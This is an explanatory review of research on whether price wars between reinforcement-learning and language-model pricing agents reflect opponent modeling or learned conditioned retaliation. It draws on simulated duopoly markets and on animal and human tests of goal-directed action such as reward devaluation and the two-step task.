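# Behavioral tests for telling opponent modeling from conditioned retaliation in pricing agents

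## Learned price wars and why their cause is disputed

Pricing algorithms are programs that set a seller's prices without a person approving each change. Hotels and airlines have used them for decades, and online marketplaces have since made them available to small sellers. Older programs follow rules that a person wrote. Newer ones use reinforcement learning, which means they try different prices, measure the profit, and learn to repeat the profitable ones, without a programmed rule for how to treat competitors.

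Competition authorities worry that pricing programs might learn to keep prices high together without any agreement between their owners. Economists call high prices collusion only when each firm keeps its price up because the others would answer a cut with a price war that would cost it more than the cut had earned. In simulations, learning programs do answer price cuts with price wars, but researchers have disagreed since 2020 about what causes those wars.

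### The simulated market

Much of the evidence comes from one small artificial market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used for their experiments. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In each period both name a price at the same moment, customers respond, and each firm collects its profit. Demand follows the logit formula, a standard description of how customers divide themselves among competing products:

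q₁ = e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here q₁ is firm 1's sales as a share of the whole market, and p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. a₁ and a₂ measure the quality of the products, and a₀ measures the appeal of buying neither. μ measures how different the products are; as it approaches zero, everyone who buys chooses the better bargain. In the standard setting, both qualities are 2, a₀ is 0, μ is 1/4 and each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm's profit for the period is (p − 1) × q.

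When both firms charge the Nash price, about 1.473, neither can raise its profit for that period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, about 1.925, maximizes their joint profit. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives each firm's profit per period as 0.2229 at the Nash price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price, about 50% more. If one firm drops to the Nash price while the other stays at the monopoly price, the firm that cut earns 0.3679 and the other earns 0.1180, so a firm that looks only one period ahead will cut its price.

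Each firm in this market tries to maximize π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …, the discounted sum of its current and future profits. The discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's. It is 0.95 in the standard setting, so a profit 14 periods away counts for about half as much as the same profit today. When firms are this patient, the threat of a price war can in principle keep prices up. To keep the learning problem small, the programs choose among only 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 (just below the Nash price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price).

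### Q-learning and frozen policies

The programs in the 2020 study use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that stores an estimated long-run value for each action in each situation and usually picks the highest. A situation, or state, is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last period. With 15 possible prices each there are 225 states, and with 15 prices to choose from in each state the table has 3,375 entries. Each firm has its own table. After every period the program revises a single entry, the one for the state s it was in and the price a it charged:

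new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ π + δ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the highest value in the table for any price a′ in that state. The learning rate α determines how much one experience changes the estimate, and it is 0.15 in the most closely studied setting.

Because of that last term, a price that tends to lead to low-value states has its own value lowered too. The table can therefore come to reflect the price war that follows a cut, even though no entry predicts the rival's next price. The rival's last price enters only as part of the market's state.

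A program that always chose the highest-valued price would never learn what the other prices earn, so in period t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt). Calvano and colleagues mostly set β at 0.000004, so the chance of a random price starts at one and halves about every 173,000 periods, and random choice alone gives each entry about 20 visits. The researchers ended a session once neither program's highest-valued price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row. Reaching that point took from about 400,000 periods to several million, depending on how much the programs explored.

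Training produces a policy, the rule an agent uses to turn what it has observed into a price. A frozen policy is a trained policy tested with learning and random exploration switched off. When two such policies play each other, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 pairs, so the sequence must eventually stay at one pair or repeat a cycle. Freezing lets an experimenter put the agent in any state and see what it does without the test changing its policy. Frozen policies are also a plausible model of actual use, since Q-learning is too slow to start from nothing in a live market, as *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes.

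### The forced price cut of 2020

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They measured profit on a scale from 0 (the Nash profit) to 1 (the monopoly profit). The firms ended at 0.85 on average in the main setting, and between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning and exploration rates.

To find out what held prices up, the team used a forced deviation, in which the experimenter imposes a price on one agent to see how both agents respond. Once a session had settled, they made one agent charge the static best response for a single period. This is the price that earns the most in that period, given the rival's price. They then returned control to the agent's learned policy. The rival followed its own policy throughout.

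In the next period the rival cut its price. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54, still above the Nash price. The agent that had made the forced cut did not return immediately to its old price. Both prices then rose, and in most cases the episode ended within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and typically reduced the discounted profit of the agent that made it by 3 to 4 percent.

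The authors considered two explanations for why firms leave their prices high. The firms might be "missing an opportunity to increase their payoff", or they might "realize that cutting the price would not be profitable" once the rival has responded. The authors favored the second explanation and described the price path as punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

Besides the lost profit, Calvano and colleagues gave two other arguments, both weaker than they look. One is that the agent forced to cut its price keeps pricing low when it regains control, even though its rival's last price is still high. They infer that the agent must be anticipating the punishment. But a table that assigns a low value to a quick return to the high price will produce this behavior, whether or not anything in the program amounts to an expectation about the rival.

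The other argument is that after small cuts, both agents went below the forced price before recovering, which a stable system drifting back to rest would not be expected to do. This counts against a system whose disturbances fade steadily, but frozen tables need not behave that way, since two neighboring price pairs can lead to very different later prices. The same study also found that in 92 percent of sessions, all 225 starting pairs led back to the long-run prices. In those sessions, prices would have recovered after any disturbance, whether or not it was a rival's price cut.

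### Rival readings of one price path

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) kept their original interpretation and defined its terms more precisely in *Algorithmic collusion*. They call collusion genuine when the programs refrain from cutting prices because they anticipate retaliation, and spurious when the programs miss a chance to earn more. From further experiments on exploration and patience, they concluded that Q-learning with random exploration can collude genuinely, though they granted that the programs have no "analytical comprehension" of their strategic situation. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the learned policies as an implicit penal code, a set of rules that assigns a punishment to each firm's deviation, and proposes to lower prices by dismantling it. This remedy would have the wrong target if the programs have no such code.

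A second group of researchers attributes the price wars to a failure to learn to compete. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) worked out how this can happen between two programs that have no memory and choose only between a high price (cooperating) and a low price (competing). While both charge the high price, each learns that it pays well. Occasionally one tries the low price, earns even more because the other is still charging the high one, and switches. The other soon follows. The low price then earns little, and each program lowers its estimate of that price's value. Because neither has tried the high price much since switching, their estimates of its value still reflect the period when both charged it, so both return to it. The cycle depends on the programs updating their estimates for rarely used actions slowly, and it disappears when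 all estimates update at the same speed.

The programs in that account cannot punish each other because they cannot observe past prices. The account therefore shows that high prices do not require retaliation, but it does not explain the price war that follows a forced cut. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) tries to explain both the high prices and the apparent punishments by simultaneous experiments and slow relearning, with no causal link between the prices and the punishments.

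A third view is that the price path shows a system returning mechanically after a disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the 2020 pattern with frozen policies and interpreted it this way. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had earlier found that price wars also followed price rises, which fits poorly with the punishment reading.

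An example from den Boer and colleagues shows how little the price path settles by itself. Their market has only two prices, high (the monopoly price) and low (the Nash price). Firms A and B both charge the high price except after a period in which A alone was low, when both charge the low price. If A is forced to cut its price once, both firms are low in the next period and high again in the one after. A gains 0.0304 in the first period and loses 0.1146 in the second, so the cut is unprofitable at a discount factor of 0.95. This is a small version of the 2020 pattern. Yet A would never respond if B undercut it, so high prices last here only because B does not take the opportunity to collect 0.3679 a period forever.

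The example still involves some punishment, since B's rule makes A's price cut unprofitable. A defender of the 2020 reading could fairly say that half of a scheme is present, but the price path does not show that threats restrain both firms.

The camps have since moved somewhat closer. In the 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and his co-authors accept that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, though only on timescales that do not matter to a firm's objective. That claim is mostly about practical risk and leaves open what a trained agent is doing when it cuts its price.

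### Agents that run on language models

Newer pricing agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, complicate the matter. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had these models set prices in essentially the same market for 300 periods per run. In every period, the model received a prompt instructing it to maximize the firm's long-run profit and giving the unit cost and a price ceiling. The prompt also listed both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. The model then explained its reasoning, wrote down plans and insights, and set a price. It kept no memory between calls, so the experimenters copied its plans and insights into the next period's prompt. The instructions did not mention retaliation or collusion, or reveal that the competitor was a machine.

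The agents priced above the Nash level within a few hundred periods, without any training in the market. The main runs used GPT-4, and the result held with the later GPT-5.2. When a rival lowered its price, the agents on average lowered theirs, and the effect faded over several periods. In some of their plans, the agents wrote about avoiding a price war.

Language model agents differ from Q-learning agents in ways that affect any test. A Q-learning agent can learn to retaliate only from the profits it earned in this market against this partner, whereas a language model was trained on a great deal of human writing, presumably including much about price wars, and may retaliate without ever having been in one. An experimenter can also list a Q-learning agent's response to all 225 states, but a language model can be given an unlimited number of different texts and may respond to the same text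 differently the next time.

A language model writes sentences that look like predictions of what the rival will do, which an agent that looks up prices in a table never does. Those sentences may produce the price or merely accompany it, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) advises care in interpreting such explanations.

For both kinds of agent, a price war can have more than one cause. The agent may choose its prices using an opponent model, which predicts the rival's future prices and how they depend on the agent's own. It would then cut its price to change what the rival does next. Or the cut may be conditioned retaliation, where the rival's past price triggers the cut under a rule learned from past rewards, and the agent does not predict how the rival will respond. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) warns that results resembling collusion need not involve intent or any understanding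 of punishment. The forced cut of 2020 showed that agents retaliate, and roughly how hard and for how long, but not whether they retaliate because of the effect they predict it will have.

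## Four explanations of a price war and what each predicts

When one firm cuts its price and a rival's pricing agent then lowers its own, there are at least four possible explanations. The agent's low price may be part of a return to the prices where the two firms' policies usually settle, with no retaliation involved. The agent may be following a fixed rule that responds to the cut, which is conditioned retaliation. It may still be learning, and moving away from the high price because that price has recently earned less. Or it may be predicting the first firm's future prices and choosing its own accordingly. Experiments can distinguish these explanations only where their predictions differ.

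### No retaliation

With learning off, each firm's price depends only on the two prices of the previous period. If f is firm 1's policy and g is firm 2's, then

p₁(t) = f(p₁(t−1), p₂(t−1)) and p₂(t) = g(p₁(t−1), p₂(t−1)).

A resting point is a price pair that f and g map to itself, or a repeating cycle of pairs. On this explanation, a forced cut moves the market to an unfamiliar pair, and the prices that follow are the path from there to the resting point. That path may include low prices, but so would the paths after other disturbances.

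Prices can return in this way without any training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled pairs of tables with random numbers, and after a forced change these pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials. They took about 14 periods to do so, compared with five for trained pairs.

Anyone who favors this explanation must also say why the resting prices are high if no threat keeps them high. One answer is the cycle of learning errors that Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. In their model, two players each hold two dollars and decide whether to put the money into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally whether or not they contributed. If both contribute, each ends with 2g. If only one does, the contributor gets g and the other gets 2 + g. If neither does, each keeps 2. Keeping the money always pays more, just as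 a low price does in a one-period pricing game.

Each player stores one estimate for contributing and one for keeping, and acts at random with probability ε. At ε = 0.1, a player that currently favors contributing does so 95% of the time, so it updates that estimate 19 times as often as the other. The players experiment independently, but their errors are correlated because each one's payoffs depend on what both do.

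Banchio and Mantegazza show that when players start with equal estimates, cooperation can last only if ε is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). At g = 1.8 this limit is about 0.67, so cooperation is possible even when players experiment very often. Below the limit, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. Either both players end up keeping their money, or their two estimates become equal and they contribute between half and all of the time.

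This mechanism can explain how prices became high and why they sometimes collapse and recover during training. But it stops when learning stops. If the policies are frozen and one is forced to cut its price, the dip that follows must come from the path the policies take back to their resting point.

High prices can also persist because the firms never discovered that undercutting is profitable. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that this happens with positive probability to Q-learning firms whose tables start at zero. Their proof considers the case where every firm happens to charge the high price throughout its experimental phase. The same argument works for the competitive price, so which price persists depends on chance in the early experiments. Depending on the rest of the table, the resulting policy may be a grim trigger or contain no punishment, and the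 market price would be the same either way.

### Conditioned retaliation

Conditioned retaliation has the same formula, p₁(t) = f(p₁(t−1), p₂(t−1)), but here past rewards have shaped f so that the agent sets a lower price when the rival's last price was lower. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that in models where Q-learning produces such schemes, the programs can typically condition on the opponent's past prices.

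Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two rules into the standard table by hand to show that it can represent retaliation. Their reactive rule charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and a high price otherwise. Their grim rule does this too, but it also charges the Nash price whenever its own last price was the Nash price, so the agent's own past price records that a price war is under way. When a scripted rival undercut for five periods and then raised its price again, the reactive rule retaliated for exactly five periods and the grim rule never stopped retaliating.

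A punishment scheme must respond to departures from a particular price path and make those departures unprofitable, so a price drop alone is not enough to establish one. The scheme may respond to any departure from that path, including a price rise. The price wars that Epivent and Lambin found after price rises therefore count against a rule aimed at undercutting, but they do not exclude retaliation altogether.

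A pricing rule can also punish price cuts without having been learned for that purpose. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models against a scripted rival that undercut the monopoly price in about half of all periods. Only a deep price war would have deterred this rival, and the models almost never tried one. They learned instead to copy the rival's last price, because matching a cut was profitable in the next period. When Tran and Yu paired such a model with a copy of itself, each matched the other's cuts, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

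### Continued learning

The third explanation is that the agent's policy is changing. A rival's cut reduces what the agent earns at its usual price, so the estimate for that price falls until another price has a higher estimate. In Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.15, each visit to a table entry closes 15% of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence. Closing half of the gap takes between four and five visits to the same entry, even if the evidence stays constant, and the table has 3,375 entries. The response in the first period after an unfamiliar move must therefore come from the old policy. The main signs of a learner are a delay before its behavior changes and a different response when the same situation recurs.

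A learner of this kind can charge high prices without making or receiving threats. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues study a seller that uses a no-regret algorithm, whose average profit over time is nearly as good as that of the best single price in hindsight. The other seller draws its prices from a fixed probability distribution and ignores the learner. If that distribution earns the second seller at least as much as pricing at random would, prices end up within a constant factor of the monopoly price, and both sellers benefit. They calculate numerically that this factor is about 0.74 or more. The learner's price depends on what the rival has charged, but only through accumulated experience.

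Freezing a Q-learning agent rules out this explanation. It is harder to rule out for an agent built on a language model, because the record of past prices in its prompt grows during the test and may change its behavior even though the model's parameters stay fixed.

### Opponent models

An agent that plans with an opponent model chooses its current and future prices p(t), p(t+1), … to maximize

π(p(t), r̂(t)) + δπ(p(t+1), r̂(t+1)) + δ²π(p(t+2), r̂(t+2)) + …

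Here r̂(t) is the price the agent predicts the rival will charge in period t. The agent charges the first price in the best plan and can recalculate next period.

The prediction can take two forms. In a **price forecast**, r̂ does not depend on the agent's own plan. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) gives fictitious play as the classic example, in which the agent treats its opponent as a fixed set of probabilities over actions. In a **reaction forecast**, each predicted price depends on the prices the agent charges beforehand. Only a reaction forecast is an opponent model in the full sense, because it predicts how the agent's own choice will change the rival's.

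An agent that forecasts only the rival's price treats its own price today as affecting only today's profit. It can therefore maximize each period's profit separately, and it always charges the static best response to the predicted price. Such an agent will follow a rival's price cuts, but it has no reason to go below the static best response, and the discount factor does not affect its choice. For an agent that forecasts the rival's reaction, a very low price today can be worth the lost profit if it leads the rival to charge more later. This is the only one of the four explanations in which the agent cuts its price to change what the rival does.

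Cho and Williams (2024) give a simple version of each forecast in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*. Suppose a firm has no costs and sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is the rival's. If it expects the rival to charge 4 whatever happens, its best price is 4, which is the Nash price in this market. If only the forecast changes, and the firm expects the rival to match its price exactly, its best price rises to 6, which maximizes the two firms' joint profit.

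Even an agent that forecasts its rival's reactions may cut its price for other reasons. The firms in Cho and Williams's model care only about current profit and cannot punish each other. Occasionally, chance shocks move both prices in the same direction. Each firm then estimates that the other follows its price, and both raise prices to near the level that maximizes joint profit. Once prices reach that level, the correlation fades and the firms undercut each other until they are back at the Nash price. A plot of these prices resembles a cartel breaking down in a price war.

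An observer can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an agent forecasts its rivals' reactions when it does not. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers that estimate demand from small price experiments and may not see every rival's price. If an unseen rival tends to raise its price at the same moments as a seller, the seller loses fewer customers than it otherwise would and underestimates how sensitive they are to its own price. Under certain conditions on demand, the sellers settle at the prices they would choose if they expected unseen rivals to move with them, even though they never reason about a rival's reaction. Price levels consistent with forecasting rivals' reactions are therefore weak evidence that an agent does so.

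Researchers who build learning agents make a similar distinction. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes anticipating an opponent's next learning step from shaping that step, which means adjusting one's own strategy so that the opponent's learning moves in a helpful direction.

### Why training blurs the difference

Suppose that the partner's policy g is fixed. In state s, the partner will charge g(s). If the agent charges a, the next state s′ is the pair (a, g(s)), and the long-run value of that choice is

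V(s, a) = π(a, g(s)) + δ × max V(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the agent's next price a′. An agent with a perfect opponent model could find these values by calculation. Q-learning finds them by trial and error: its update leaves an entry unchanged exactly when the entry satisfies this equation. A fully accurate table and a perfect planner therefore choose the same price in every state, apart from ties.

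The table contains only the totals that resulted from playing against g, not g itself. When δ is above 0, those totals include the later consequences of each price, so an agent with a frozen table can punish for the right number of periods and then raise its price again without predicting anything when it acts. If training uses δ = 0, the last term disappears and the table can reflect only immediate profit. Finding that agents trained with a higher δ retaliate more would show that later consequences shaped the policy, but not that the agent considers them when it chooses a price.

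Training that uses an opponent model can still produce a fixed rule. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes an earlier method in which each agent, while learning, accounts for how its own policy will change the opponent's next update. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and needs no prediction after training.

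The planner and the table behave differently when the partner, the profits or the discount factor changes after training. A planner that has the new information can recalculate at once, while the frozen table still gives the answer to the old problem.

### The two-price market

The market of den Boer and colleagues has only two prices, high (monopoly) and low (Nash), so it is small enough to solve completely. Each firm earns R = 0.3375 when both prices are high and P = 0.2229 when both are low. If only one firm cuts its price, it earns T = 0.3679 and the other earns S = 0.1180. A policy chooses a price for each of the four possible price pairs of the previous period, so there are 16 policies and 256 pairings. With exploration off, each policy is the best reply to the other in every state in at most three pairings: both firms always charge the low price, both use grim trigger, or both use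 win-stay lose-shift.

A constant profit x received forever is worth x/(1 − δ), which is 20x at δ = 0.95. Against a rival that always charges the high price, an agent that does the same earns 20 × 0.3375 = 6.75, and one that always cuts earns 20 × 0.3679 = 7.36. Against a grim trigger rival that nobody has yet provoked, keeping the high price is again worth 6.75. Cutting now earns T once and P in every later period:

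0.3679 + 0.95 × 20 × 0.2229 = 4.60.

An agent that correctly forecasts its rival's reactions would undercut the constant rival and hold its price against the grim one. Both rivals have charged the high price in every period so far, so a policy that depends only on a rival's past prices must treat them alike.

The threat in grim trigger works if holding the high price is worth at least as much as cutting, or R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

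δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.0304/0.1450 ≈ 0.21.

Under win-stay lose-shift, both firms charge the low price for one period after a cut and then return to the high price. Cutting therefore earns T and then P, where holding would have earned R twice, so the threat works if R + δR ≥ T + δP, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = 0.0304/0.1146 ≈ 0.27.

This threshold is higher because the punishment is shorter. Both thresholds are far below the 0.95 used in the standard setting, so a planner there would have ample reason to heed either threat.

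However, the two-price market cannot show why an agent charges the low price. Since T is larger than R and P is larger than S, the low price earns more this period whatever the rival charges. It is therefore the best reply to every unresponsive rival, and it is also the only punishment available. Suppose that an agent using win-stay lose-shift faces a rival that always charges the high price, and an experimenter forces the agent to cut its price once. The prices now differ, so the agent charges the low price again, and this repeats every period. The agent then earns 0.3679 per period, the most possible against this rival. It appears to have realized that the rival will never respond, but its rule contains no prediction about any rival.

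### Measuring costly retaliation

More prices make it possible to distinguish punishment from profitable undercutting. In the standard market, a firm's static best response p satisfies (p − 1)(1 − q) = μ, where q is its own share of sales and μ is 0.25. The best response is 1.473 to a rival fixed at the Nash price and 1.662 to a rival fixed at the monopoly price. The nearest prices on the 15-price grid are about 1.47 and 1.66.

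Retaliation is costly when the agent charges less than the static best response to the price it expects from its rival. If b is that best response, r̂ the expected price and p the price the agent actually charges, the cost is

π(b, r̂) − π(p, r̂).

Against a rival fixed at 1.925, for example, an agent in the two-price market earns the most, 0.3679, by charging the Nash price of 1.473. With more prices to choose from, it could earn 0.4117 by charging 1.662. Charging the Nash price would then give up about 11% of that profit every period. An agent exploiting the rival would stop cutting its price near 1.66, so a price well below that needs another explanation.

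Tran and Yu use a related benchmark that compares price changes. Between the Nash and monopoly prices, the static best response falls by 0.36 to 0.44 for each unit the rival cuts, so a firm that maximizes only current profit will match part of a cut. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is larger than this and the original cut does not increase the profit of the firm that made it.

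Their benchmark can still count a response as punishment when it costs nothing. Take the sessions in the 2020 experiment that had settled at an average price of 1.78. The static best response to 1.78 is about 1.61, so the forced cut averaged about 0.17. The rival then dropped its price by an average of 0.24, to 1.54, which is about 1.4 for each unit of the cut and well above 0.44. But the rival had been charging far more than its own static best response before the cut, so much of the drop could have come from giving up the high price. If the other agent was going to stay near 1.61, the rival's most profitable reply was about 1.53, and charging 1.54 cost it almost nothing. If the other agent was going straight back to 1.78, the rival's most profitable reply was 1.61, and charging 1.54 gave up a little over 1% of that period's profit.

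The cost of retaliation therefore depends on the price the agent expects its rival to charge, which the experimenter usually cannot see. Holding the rival at one known price for many periods largely removes this difficulty, but the agent may still price too low by mistake. A tabular Q-learning agent rarely visits some states during training, so its estimates for them may be poor. To count as retaliation, the low prices must also depend on what the rival did.

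### What each explanation predicts

Different explanations can be true of the same agent at different times. For example, a Q-learning agent adapts during training and may then carry a retaliatory rule into a frozen test. The table below gives the predictions for each explanation on its own. "Continued learning" means learning stays on during the test, and the two forecasting agents can update their forecasts as they see new prices. For the discount factor, the experimenter changes δ after training and gives the agent the new value if the agent can use it.

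| Test | No retaliation | Conditioned retaliation | Continued learning | Price forecast only | Reaction forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive rival at a fixed price | Price goes wherever the policy leads, with no special response to cuts | Retaliation continues while the trigger is present, even at a cost | Old response at first, then a gradual move toward the static best response | Static best response once the forecast is right | Costly cuts may occur at first, but stop once the agent predicts that they change nothing |
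| Price changes of new sizes and directions | Return to the same resting point after cuts and rises alike | Response follows the learned trigger and may fit new sizes badly | First response comes from the old policy and improves with repetition | Follows the static best response to the predicted price | Response fits the new change at once if the forecast covers it |
| Comparison with an exact best response | Profitable deviations may remain, even at the usual prices | Close to optimal where training was thorough, possibly poor elsewhere | Gap tends to shrink with experience if the partner is stable | Loses profit where the rival's reactions matter | Small gap wherever the forecast is accurate |
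| New discount factor without retraining | No change | No change | Gradual change as new updates use the new value | No change | Immediate change, with no costly retaliation at δ = 0 |
| Edited memory of past prices | Edit moves the agent to another point on its route back | A false record of a cut sets off retaliation | Old response to the edited record, then correction through experience | Price changes only if the edit changes the predicted price | Retaliation stops if the record shows that the rival never responds to it |

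## How experiments on animals and people identify acting for a result

Psychologists studying rats had long faced the problem that a habit and a plan can produce the same behavior. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because pressing has brought food before and the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. An experimenter cannot tell which by watching the rat until something about the food or the lever changes.

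### Devaluing the reward

In an outcome devaluation experiment, an animal learns to perform an action for a food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive without involving the action. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. They then made some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for and others ill after eating the free food. When the rats were returned to the lever, those that had developed an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

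Both groups had the same lever and the same history of rewards for pressing it, and both had been ill. They differed only in how much they valued the food that pressing used to bring. The rats must therefore have remembered which food the lever produced and taken its new value into account.

An example shows why a habit would fail this test. Suppose a press brings a pellet one time in ten and a pellet is worth 10 to the rat. A habit stores only the product, a value of 1 for pressing, while a planner stores the chance and the worth separately. If illness reduces the worth of a pellet to −5, the planner recalculates the value of a press as −0.5 and stops pressing. The habit's stored value stays at 1 until the rat presses again and gets a pellet it dislikes.

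For this reason experimenters run the test in extinction, meaning that presses no longer produce food. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats first learned which lever to press for each signal. Some then received lithium chloride, which causes nausea, paired with the sucrose pellets, while others received harmless salt. With no pellets available, both groups pressed equally often. When presses produced pellets again, the lithium group pressed less. An experimenter who ran only the test with pellets would have wrongly concluded that these rats were pressing for the pellets, when they were learning from the new ones. Animals also learn during extinction that pressing no longer works, so the earliest presses are the most informative.

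Even a rat that plans will keep pressing, and so fail the test, if it has not discovered that the pellets are now unpleasant. Rats learn a food's new value largely by eating it, so experimenters check that the animals refuse the food when it is freely available.

A common refinement uses two levers that produce different flavors. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) explains that the experimenter devalues one flavor and sees whether the animal avoids the lever that produces it. A general loss of appetite would reduce pressing on both levers. The paper also notes that with enough training, under the right conditions, animals stop responding to devaluation. The same press can begin as an act aimed at food and become a habit, so the test result applies only to the animal's stage of training at the time.

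### Breaking the link between action and reward

Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before and makes the action pointless. Suppose that a press brings a pellet within the next few seconds 20% of the time. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets, so that a rat that does not press also has a 20% chance of getting one in the same interval. The usual measure of the link is

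ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press),

and it has fallen from 0.2 to 0. Pressing still pays as often as it ever did, so a habit that reflects only how often presses were followed by food has no reason to weaken. A rat that is sensitive to what its press adds should press less, and rats generally do.

This evidence is harder to interpret than evidence from devaluation, because the rat can only discover the new arrangement by experiencing it, which gives ordinary trial-and-error learning time to work. Eating the free food also takes time away from pressing the lever. Experimenters control for this by using two levers that deliver different foods and giving away only one of the foods. Eating then interferes with pressing both levers, but only one lever has lost its link to its food.

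Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned these two procedures into a general standard in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). Under their standard, an observer can explain an action by what the animal believes and wants only if the action depends on both the causal link between the action and its result (the belief criterion) and how much the animal currently wants that result (the desire criterion).

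Behavior that looks purposeful, such as a chick running to a food bowl, can fail the belief criterion. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger arranged for the bowl to retreat when a chick approached and to come closer when the chick walked away, but the chicks kept running after the bowl.

In a price war, the belief is that cutting the price will change what the rival charges later, and the desire is for the later profit. Using a rival that doesn't respond to the agent's prices removes the causal link between the price cut and the rival's later prices, and lowering the agent's discount factor reduces the value of the later profit.

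### The two-step task

A devaluation test yields one measurement per animal. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task in which the value of each result keeps changing, so every trial is a small devaluation test. Seventeen people each played 201 trials. On each trial they first chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and B did the opposite. On either screen they then chose between two options, which paid money with probabilities that drifted between 25% and 75%. The participants knew that each symbol led more often to one screen and that this would not change, but they had to learn which screen it was.

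The informative trials are those where the unusual screen appears. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on blue against the odds, and wins. A habit strengthens A, because choosing A ended in a win. A planner works out the value of each symbol from the screens it leads to:

value of A = 0.7 × V(pink) + 0.3 × V(blue)

value of B = 0.3 × V(pink) + 0.7 × V(blue)

If the win raises V(blue) by 0.1, the value of A rises by 0.03 and the value of B rises by 0.07. The planner therefore becomes more likely to switch to B, even though it won after choosing A.

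The participants used both habit and planning. A win made 14 of the 17 more likely to repeat their choice, as habit predicts. For 10 of them, the effect of a win also depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen, in the direction planning predicts. Daw and colleagues could attribute this dependence to knowledge of the links between symbols and screens, because those links stayed fixed while the value of the screens changed. In a model that combines the two methods, the median participant's weight on planning was 39%.

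### Habits that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues showed that this inference can fail. They simulated a simplified version of the task with one option per screen, in which the usual screen appeared 80% of the time. The payoff probability was 0.8 on one screen and 0.2 on the other, and these values swapped every 50 trials.

One statistical problem was that a simple reinforcement learner produced the planner's pattern even though its updates did not depend on which screen had appeared. When such a learner strongly favors one symbol, that symbol is usually the better one, and choosing it makes wins on the usual screen more common. The learner then repeats the choice because it already favored that symbol. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the previous choice was the better one removed this false sign of planning.

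The other problem is that a learner can treat past events as part of its current situation. One simulated learner used the previous trial's screen and outcome as a cue. It learned by trial and error to choose A after a win on pink or a loss on blue, and B after a win on blue or a loss on pink. This fixed four-entry rule takes no account of where A or B will lead, yet it produced the planner's pattern even with the correction. It could be told apart from planning only because its choices did not depend on anything before the previous trial.

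A more elaborate learner kept a running estimate of which screen was currently giving rewards more often and chose the symbol it associated with that condition. Its behavior was very similar to the planner's, and with well-chosen settings it won about as often. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to sessions of 10,000 trials, but they expected this to be much harder with real data. They also describe the running estimate as a kind of model of the world, though it does not predict what an action will lead to, so the distinction between habit and planning is not sharp.

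They doubted that this explains most of the human results, because the participants knew the structure of the task and played only about 200 trials. They were mainly concerned about animals that train for a long time. Q-learning pricing agents are more like those animals, and the rival's last price can serve as the cue for a retaliatory habit.

Akam and colleagues propose reversing the links during the experiment, so that A then leads mostly to blue. A planner that tracks the links can adjust easily, but the rule "after a win on pink, choose A" now gives the wrong answer. A rule would keep working only if it also depended on which links currently hold. Reversing the links is therefore a harder test for a sophisticated habit than changing how rewarding each screen is, because a long-trained habit may already include a response to changes in reward.

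The original task also gives people little reason to plan. In simulations, the best planner won on 55.7% of trials and the best simple reinforcement learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning did not improve performance in this task. In the simplified version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the simple learner on 59.4%, so a failure to plan is more informative there.

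### Returning favors with and without a future

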